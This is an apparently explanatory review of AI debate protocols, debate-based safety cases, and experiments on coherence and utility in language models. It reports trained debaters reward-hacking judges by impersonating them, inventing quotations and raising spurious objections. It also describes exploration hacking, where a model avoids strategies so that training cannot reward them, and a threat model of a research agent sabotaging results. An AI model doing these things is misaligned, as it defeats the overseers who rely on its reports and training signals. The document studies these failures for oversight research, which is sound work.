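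Theorists judge such a protocol by two properties. Completeness means that an honest debater with a good argument can win, and soundness means that a dishonest one can't do well. In prover-estimator debate with d levels of subclaims:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim and her decomposition is ρ-stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d + 1), even against a Bob with unlimited computation.
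- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most p/ρ^(d + 1) + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256, or 0.0039. If she is right on 90% of questions, she earns at most 0.0035 + η, so training can reliably reward the difference only if η is well below 0.0004. Bob's computation grows as 1/η² and as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for 10 subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The claim that Bob needs only about as much effort as Alice is true when each step has a handful of subclaims and the margin is not too small.

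Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that an honest Bob can win even if stability fails, so the protocol does not start accepting false claims. It does then reject some true ones, because an honest Alice loses if every argument she can find is delicate. The protocol rejects both obfuscated arguments and delicate honest ones without distinguishing between them, so its usefulness depends on how many true claims have a robust argument.

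The main theorem of the 2025 preprint contained an error. It defined stability using the conditional probability that one subclaim is wrong given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version, which instead limits the probability of error in each subclaim separately.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. Bob checks how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random according to a fixed rule, and the debate moves on to it. At the lowest level a human judge checks the remaining subclaim.

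In the main example, Alice claims that most of the papers on some question support a conclusion. Suppose there are 99 papers, so that a majority is 50. If Alice reports that 66 support the conclusion but fewer than 50 do, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has a chance of just over 1/4 of finding a misreported paper by checking one of the 66 at random. If she reports that only 50 support it, misreporting a single paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain.

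| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | False ones needed to overturn the majority | Chance that one random check finds a false paper | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. It is the smallest total weight that can be distributed over the subclaims so that every set whose joint failure would overturn the conclusion has a weight of at least 1. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so if the false subclaims would overturn the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

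The weights need not be equal. Suppose a conclusion needs a laboratory result and at least one of two field studies, and Alice claims that all three are sound. The conclusion fails if the laboratory result is wrong or if both field studies are. Giving the laboratory result a weight of 1 and each field study a weight of 1/2 means that either failure involves subclaims with a weight of at least 1, out of a total of 2. Bob checks the laboratory result half the time and each field study a quarter of the time. If the conclusion is false, he finds a false subclaim at least half the time, even if he knows nothing about laboratories or field studies.

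The chances multiply across levels. Suppose there are three levels, each claim rests on 99 subclaims, and the sensitivity is 4 at every step. The bottom level then has 99³ = 970,299 claims, and a false answer at the top gives Bob at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of reaching a false claim there. Sixty-four debates would expose Alice about 63% of the time, and about 290 would expose her 99% of the time. If she could rely on 50 of the 99 subclaims at every step, exposing her would take on the order of 50³ = 125,000 debates.

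The savings disappear when every subclaim has to hold. The halving method in the million-step calculation splits each claim into two halves that must both be right, so its sensitivity is 2, and twenty levels require about 2²⁰ debates, as many as there are steps. With a sensitivity of 4, ten levels need about a million debates. Mathematical proofs and computer programs are therefore poor candidates, because one false step can invalidate the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers might use machine-checked proofs for such claims and debate where evidence is uncertain but plentiful, as in much of empirical science.

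### How much better a protocol could do

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of a certain kind can improve much on theirs. If a tree has d levels, the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, and no question appears twice at the bottom, then any checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.1, that is 52 judgements. The bound holds even if an honest Bob works with the judge and both can see the whole tree.

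The bound does not conflict with doubly-efficient debate, because the count includes judgements that Bob predicts for himself. In that protocol, a person judges only one step, but Bob has to work through the whole argument.

The bound treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can ask for a verdict on any question but can't see how people reach it. Some classical proof systems are much more powerful because the checker can use the code of the calculation it is checking. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this could be done with human judgement, since it would require something like reading its code. They leave open whether some weaker departure from the black box would help, or whether Bob could exploit limits on Alice's computation. Every theoretical debate protocol so far has used the black box, so their result suggests where new work would have to start.

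### Dominant strategies and Stackelberg equilibria

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does. Defecting is dominant in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, every player uses a dominant strategy. A Stackelberg equilibrium has a leader, who commits to a strategy, and a follower, who sees it and replies as well as possible. The leader chooses the strategy that does best given the follower's reply.

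Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg guarantee, with Alice as leader. For any dishonest strategy Alice chooses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her reward low, but that strategy depends on how she lies. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is dominant for both debaters. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, and Bob will expose a false claim by following one fixed rule if the debate is repeated often enough.

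This affects how easily developers can train the debaters. Suppose Alice can hide her flaws in either chemistry or statistics, and Bob has the capacity to learn the tricks of only one field. If she settles on chemistry, he can learn to catch her there, but if she then switches to statistics, training rewards her for lying until he catches up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that Bob has always adapted to her current strategy. If honesty were a dominant strategy, it would be Alice's best choice even against a half-trained Bob.

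Prover-estimator debate rewards correct answers on average over a distribution of questions, so a small share of answers may still be wrong at equilibrium. The newer protocol's guarantee applies to each question individually.

Still, the better kind of equilibrium doesn't give a strong training signal. At three levels with sensitivity 4, the guarantee allows a lying Alice to win up to 63 of every 64 debates, while an honest one wins all 64. A learner that sees only wins and losses may have to notice a gap as small as 1.6 percentage points. The gain from defecting in the long prisoner's dilemma was also small enough for noisy learning to miss. A capable Bob may do much better than the guarantee by working out which subclaims are weak, but the theorem neither assumes nor guarantees this.

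### A good strategy that training may not find

The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate constructs a suitable Bob to show that one exists. It starts with a Bob who spreads his probabilities evenly and repeatedly corrects him wherever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth. The proof limits the number of corrections, so the final Bob is reasonably small. But each correction requires the true answers, which take exponential computation to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the procedure "cannot be run". Developers would have to find Bob by training a network from rewards, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that to succeed.

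Completeness also assumes that Alice can already answer every subclaim and find a stable decomposition, not just that she intends to be honest. Debate can reward her for revealing what she knows, but the theorem does not show that training will teach her these skills.

The kernel theorems, by contrast, did show that gradient descent reaches a good solution, but for networks unlike the ones people use. Other research has studied learning in debate directly. According to Li and colleagues, Xinyi Chen and others designed algorithms in 2023 that efficiently learn the equilibrium of a debate game with exponentially many strategies, while also keeping the judge's work efficient. Algorithms with such guarantees still differ from the gradient descent that developers would use on a large language model.

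Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, note that the players of a small game, in which one can list every strategy, can compute a Stackelberg equilibrium in time proportional to the game's size. They call this weak evidence about debate, which is not such a game. Turning knowledge that a network learned from examples into step-by-step arguments might require enormous trees of arguments. Training may also settle in a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from a small change although a very different strategy would do better.

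They regard exploration hacking as the main danger, though they describe this as mostly a hunch. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. A model that avoids certain strategies, such as a counterargument it doesn't want people to learn about, will never be rewarded for using them. Its scores could then level off as if it had reached equilibrium. Ordinary training failures look similar, but they don't depend on the model's choices about what to try.

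Buhl and colleagues therefore want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking. The test can miss exploration hacking, because Bob may be avoiding the strategy that would beat her and may keep avoiding it during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees.

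### What a safety case would need

A safety case sets out, claim by claim and with evidence for each, why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. Buhl and colleagues outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Debate trains the agent beforehand and continues to train it while it is in use. The case makes four claims:

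1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small during deployment.
4. With so few errors, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The table sets out the assumptions behind these claims and how well the sketch supports them.

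| Assumption | Why the case needs it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration guarantees | A plateau in training must mean equilibrium | Several ideas, no working method |
| No obfuscated arguments | Otherwise false claims can win | Prover-estimator debate, which also needs stable arguments |
| Good human input | Judges' shared errors would become the agent's errors | Trial debates could test it where the right answers are known |
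| A low-stakes setting | A few wrong actions must be tolerable | Isolation, regular resets and a narrow range of questions |

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine another ideal system, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and puts every branch before a judge. Nobody could run it. They argue that the trained agent's answers should match those of a slightly perturbed version of this system, and that the system would mostly reach the truth. The agent therefore shares the system's weaknesses. For example, a researcher's sense of which experiments are promising may rest on long experience and be hard to defend step by step. A false claim may also survive if a term changes meaning between subclaims, and prover-estimator debate doesn't include the cross-examination that could expose this.

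The fourth claim depends on how much damage a few coordinated errors could do. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and is wrong in 0.1% of them, it makes 10 errors. Nobody knows where judging fails, so Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the errors combine to produce the most harmful result. The setting is safe only if 10 such actions can't do unacceptable damage. This argument would not apply to an agent that controls a power grid, where a single action could do that much damage.

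Buhl and colleagues also propose a final check in which the company debates each paper several times and uses the paper only if it passes every time. Li and colleagues' guarantee suggests that this might take many debates. With three levels and sensitivity 4, the guaranteed chance of catching a false paper in ten debates is only about 15%.

Buhl and colleagues don't believe that anyone could currently make a strong safety case this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly, arguing that they have borrowed their name from industries that manage serious hazards but departed from those industries' methods, which use the case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce harm. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which begins with the deployment setting and builds the training method around the argument. The criticism is fairer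 when applied to the sketch's scope, because the main case covers one threat from one agent. The company would need separate arguments for other threats, such as a chat assistant that manipulates its researchers.

Stability may be the easiest assumption to test, although Buhl and colleagues left the space for its evidence blank. Researchers could collect research questions with settled answers, ask a capable model to break each one down until a person could judge the pieces, and calculate the sensitivity at every step. If the product of the sensitivities down the tree were usually in the tens or hundreds, while the tree had hundreds of thousands of pieces, debate would save much of the checking. If the product were usually close to the number of pieces, the protocols would still be sound, but no faster than checking everything.

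## What experiments with trained debaters found

Debate theory makes testable predictions. Honest debaters should win more often than dishonest ones. Debates between more capable models should give more accurate verdicts, provided that skill at refuting arguments grows along with skill at making them, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) argues. If debate works by splitting an argument until the judge can check one piece, extra rounds should help on problems that a single exchange can't settle.

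### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In the setup described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not. The debaters argue for different answers and can show the judge certified quotations. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

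Parrish and others reported in 2022 that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and others found that debate beat consultancy when skilled people debated a story hidden from the judge, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and others found gains with language models, and more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. Also in 2024, Kenton and others found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal infer that some of the earlier benefit came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

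A judge who sees only quotations somewhat resembles the judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, who reads about 20 of a million bits. But a person could read one of these stories in about half an hour, and nobody in these debates splits a long argument into parts. The experiments mainly test whether opposing debaters bring out useful evidence.

The first attempts to train debaters used the same stories. Training did not significantly raise judges' accuracy in Anthropic's (2023) experiments, but self-play training did in the 2024 study. The 2024 result supports the prediction that better debaters help the judge, at least when the judge cannot see the text.

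### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem. A proposer wrote and defended an answer, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge labeled the answer correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score in the table gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

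| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone, debater / judge | Change in judge's score with a critic | Right verdicts the judge checked for itself, without / with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
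| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, which matters in training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

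Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. In the three pairs with gains, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. Neither condition held in the two pairs without gains. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and say that the judge has to be above a capability threshold. Five pairs are too few to settle which explanation is right. The threshold can't simply be the share of problems the judge solves alone, because a judge that solved 13% of the puzzles benefited and one that solved 59% of the programming problems did not.

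The critic was not trained to win and could agree with the proposer, so this experiment tests a different mechanism from equilibrium. Judges that benefited scored within 3 points of the critic, so they most likely improved by adopting the critic's better answers. The paper also cites Engels and others (2025), who compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in skill, but all four games worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

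### Training against a judge that never learns

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model's verdicts supply the reward. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob writes a critique. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge is not trained. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

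Without Bob, Alice's reward rose while her accuracy eventually fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. She learned to insert text impersonating the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of her answers contained it by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice kept her accuracy. Her peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when her reward was based on the true answers.

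The gain of 2.1 points in peak accuracy is small, but it closes about 45% of the gap to training on true answers. The lasting accuracy is more useful, because developers without true answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of the delay in cheating may have come from the training setup, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

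Kenton and colleagues also set debaters from different stages of training against each other. Both players improved early on, then levelled off after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles. This is consistent with an equilibrium, but also with the local equilibria and exploration failures that worried Buhl and colleagues. Each debater faced only opponents from slightly earlier or later in training, so the test could not show whether a very different strategy would have won.

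Bob's behaviour supports the theory less well. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late training he rarely conceded, because his reward depended on Alice losing. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. In the 2018 proposal, each agent chooses its own answer, so neither has to attack the truth to win. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

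In a further test, Bob trained with the true answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when that alone earned the reward, but improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This counts against the assumption that an honest debater can always win.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and others (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the starting model, which led Wells and others to weaken it by cutting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In both experiments, debate improved answers without making the critic honest. This result is useful to a developer who will deploy only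 the proposer, but it does not support an equilibrium argument that relies on both sides playing honestly.

### Does the critic need training too?

Self-play matters in the theory because Bob has to keep up with Alice. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this without training. It sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 model calls per question. It then chose the samples that the judge scored best for each side, which imitates the pressure of training and lets researchers vary that pressure separately for each player. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a weaker open model.

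On programming problems, selecting solutions against the judge, with no critic, raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Selecting the best of ten critiques instead of using an ordinary one made almost no difference on programming, puzzles or formal proofs. This goes against the prediction that a stronger opponent helps more, though this comparison used only 28 questions, too few to detect small gains.

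Kenton and colleagues got the opposite result in preliminary runs. Debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. The two results are compatible if a fixed critic is good enough until the proposer learns its weaknesses. Long training can reveal a trick that works on every question, unlike picking the best of ten answers to one question.

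### People and language models as judges

The 2026 experiments described so far all used language models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about one of ten scientific or technological topics, and another copy defended a false one. Participants chose one of the two statements before and after reading the arguments. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

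Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Because one debater always defended the true statement, 57.6% is also the honest debater's win rate. This supports the claim that honesty has an advantage, but only a modest one. Judges in the debate condition started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may be a drift back towards chance.

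Language models that judged the same debates gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a statistically significant change), and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The contrast in the paper's title is easy to misread, because Sonnet 4 was still far more accurate after the debate than the human judges and had much less room to improve. Gemma's result is more worrying, because a judge with near-chance accuracy can't reward honesty.

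Several judges can do better than one. When groups of people voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, and discussion among the judges brought no significant further gain. In three-member panels of identical models, a minority judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while one with the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. In panels of different models, minority judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

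*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models without debate training could choose a side. It used 145 moral and other subjective questions, and first measured which side each model favoured. Models persuaded the judge more often when they defended their own view, which fits the idea that lying is harder. But when a description of the judge suggested an opposing view, they tended to choose the judge's side. A separate model also rated their arguments against their own views as better than their arguments for them. When debaters took turns, speaking second gave a clear advantage, so a verdict can depend on speaking order as well as on the truth.

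### Rebuttals and recursion

When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening, the judge gave the same verdict as before in 94% to 99% of cases in the pairs where debate helped. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues saw no advantage from a rebuttal with their normal judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, a rebuttal nearly made up for the weakness. Instead of refining the dispute, however, one debater invented quotations and the other replied with capital letters and accusations, although the judge did pay more attention to the mathematics.

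Most of the benefit in these experiments came from a single critique, which suggests that recursion, the source of the theory's power, is not what helped. A single critique corresponds to the theory's two-statement game, not to the long debates that reach PSPACE. A critic can often refute a program by naming one input on which it fails, and the judge can check that directly. The rebuttals in these debates also defend the whole answer again, whereas each exchange in the halving method narrows the dispute to a smaller claim. The experiments therefore don't show whether recursion works on problems that need it.

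One attempt to train a recursive protocol failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, built prover-estimator debate with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions from QuALITY. They updated the estimator at every step and the prover every fifth step, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

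Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between equilibrium incentives and gradient-based learning, not to the size of the models. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because models that can't break a claim into relevant parts don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the debates were too shallow for obfuscated arguments to arise. The experiment does show that correct incentives alone don't teach a model to split up arguments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would.

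### An experiment that would test transfer

A direct test would vary the two quantities that matter in the theory, the depth of the problem and the gap in computation between the debaters. Researchers could generate calculations of 16 to about a million steps, plant one false step in half of them, and use a judge that can check only one step. They would train debaters under the halving protocol, giving the dishonest side one, ten or a hundred times the honest side's reasoning budget. At regular points in training, they would freeze the debaters, assign one to defend the true result and the other a false one, and record how often the honest side won. A second group of debaters would train with one critique and no further exchanges.

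If recursion works, the honest side should keep winning as calculations get longer, as long as the number of exchanges grows too, while the single-critique group falls behind. Some decline is compatible with the theory, because a debater that occasionally picks the wrong half fails more often when there are more exchanges. Researchers can measure how often debaters pick the wrong half and allow for it. If extra exchanges still made no difference on the longest problems, recursion would not transfer to trained debaters.

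Doubly-efficient debate predicts that extra computation won't help the dishonest debater, so it would be evidence against the prediction if the honest debater won less often as the gap in computation widened. If the honest debater's win rate rose early in training and then fell, at the same depth and gap, that would mean the debaters were learning the judge's weaknesses faster than each other's. Repeating the test with arguments that contain obfuscated flaws would show whether the newer protocols help. Guan and Hou propose a similar stress test, with deep trees, hidden flaws and unequal checking effort, but only once training is stable on simpler claims.

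## Whether more capable systems behave more like ideal agents

Trained debaters fall well short of perfect play, but a defender of the debate theorems can reply that stronger models will play better. Arguments about power-seeking optimizers and universal agents similarly depend on real systems moving closer to the ideal as they become more capable.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) used the word "supercoherent" for the property that such arguments expect of a superintelligence, which is that all its behaviour would consistently serve one goal. He suspected the opposite, since people are the cleverest creatures on the planet and are often inconsistent. He also ran a small survey in which four people listed a total of 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by how well a single fixed goal would explain each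 entry's behaviour. The more intelligent an entry seemed to one group, the less coherent it seemed to the other. These rankings are the impressions of eleven people, so they are better evidence of how people use the word "coherent" than of how a future AI system will act.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that doesn't depend on impressions. They ran a model on the same question many times, usually 30, and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it is large when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around the average.

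ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1, all its error comes from inconsistency between attempts.

The result depends on how one averages the answers. The paper's main version averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each option. Another version, based on the Brier score, averages the probabilities themselves and squares the distances. The table applies both to a model that picks one of four options on each attempt:

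| Attempts with the right answer | Attempts with the most common wrong answer | Attempts with the other two | Error-incoherence, main version | Error-incoherence, Brier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 93% | 50% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 85% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 22% | 19% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model that is nearly always right has the highest score and the one that is reliably wrong has the lowest, because the measure depends on what a model's errors consist of, not how many there are.

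### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 500 real software bugs that each model tried to fix 30 times, and questions about how the model would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as being disconnected. On one safety question, which they chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

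When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than that of natural variation in length.

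On 5,700 general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had less error from both bias and variance. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate for all groups of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. For example, suppose a small model's bias² and variance are both 0.4. If a larger model cuts bias² to 0.1 but variance only to 0.2, total error drops from 0.8 to 0.3 while error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the same questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest group.

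Hägele and colleagues trained networks with between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters to act as optimizers. A hand-written program generated 20,000 paths that descended in small steps to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, and the networks learned to predict the program's next step, written out as digits. Each network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over a long sequence of steps.

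If the same holds for large models, an AI system would come to aim at the right thing before it became a reliable optimizer, the reverse of the order that the classic warnings assume. But the networks in this test always chose their most probable next digit, so their variance came from different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one problem. They were also thousands of times smaller than the language models in the other experiments, and their training data perfectly demonstrated a single objective.

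Averaging can remove scattered errors. With o4-mini, averaging the probabilities from E attempts cut the variance to about 1/E and left the bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.2 and variance is 0.6, averaging 32 attempts lowers error-incoherence from 75% to about 9%. That works for exam questions, but an agent that has to choose between two actions can't take both and average the results.

### Does scattered error say anything about goals?

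*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the main published criticism, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is close to 100%, but that is no reason to believe it won't pursue a harmful goal. Likewise, almost all the error of the near-optimal robot that occasionally presses its off switch is variance, so the measure classes a nearly perfect optimizer as a "hot mess".

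Another part of the criticism is that bias can reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of inclination. The small networks in the optimizer experiment had high bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming for another point. Similarly, a consistent wrong answer to a science question usually reflects a misconception. Bias on such tests is therefore a poor measure of whether a system is pursuing a wrong goal, and a lower share of bias is weak evidence that it isn't.

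*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) raises a problem with the measure itself. For a model that picks a single option each time, the main version is roughly

(1 − share of the most common answer) ÷ (1 − share of the right answer).

Whenever the right answer is also the most common one, the two shares are equal and the ratio is 1, no matter how rarely the model errs. The right answer is the most common one on more questions for larger models, so more of their remaining error counts as variance. When the researchers measured model families again, the original measure was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest, but four alternative measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The claim that scale makes models less consistent therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure. This objection applies less to the finding about longer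 reasoning, because accuracy hardly differed between the long and short attempts.

In reply to the criticism, one of the Hot Mess researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The team later revised its blog post but defended the paper, arguing that a model whose unintended behaviour varies between attempts is safer than one that always errs in the same direction, because its copies won't all push towards the same bad outcome. This is a reasonable point about accidents, but, as Hägele and colleagues say, it doesn't apply when developers reward the wrong thing. They split bias into a part that comes from missing the training objective and a part that comes from the objective differing from what people intended. More capable models should have less variance and less of the first kind of bias, so the second kind would dominate. Gao and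 colleagues measured an example of the second kind using proxy rewards. The Hot Mess experiments used tasks with clear right answers, so they are no reason to worry less about such errors.

Other readers objected that AI companies are working hard to make models stay on course for longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the tasks they can complete has grown quickly. This is compatible with the study's findings, because a newer model can finish a task that its predecessor couldn't and still fail inconsistently on tasks near its own limit. The three commercial models in the study also date from the first half of 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so its results can't show how today's most capable models behave.

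### Preferences that fit a utility function

A second line of work found that models do come to resemble one kind of ideal agent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a utility function that explains the choices. In their version each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

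P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The fit improved steadily with scale, as did transitivity, which fails when a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing randomly within each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires.

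To test whether models value some states as a means to others, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two final outcomes. Suppose one starting point has a 70% chance of leading to the good outcome and the other a 20% chance. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, an ideal agent values the starting points at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

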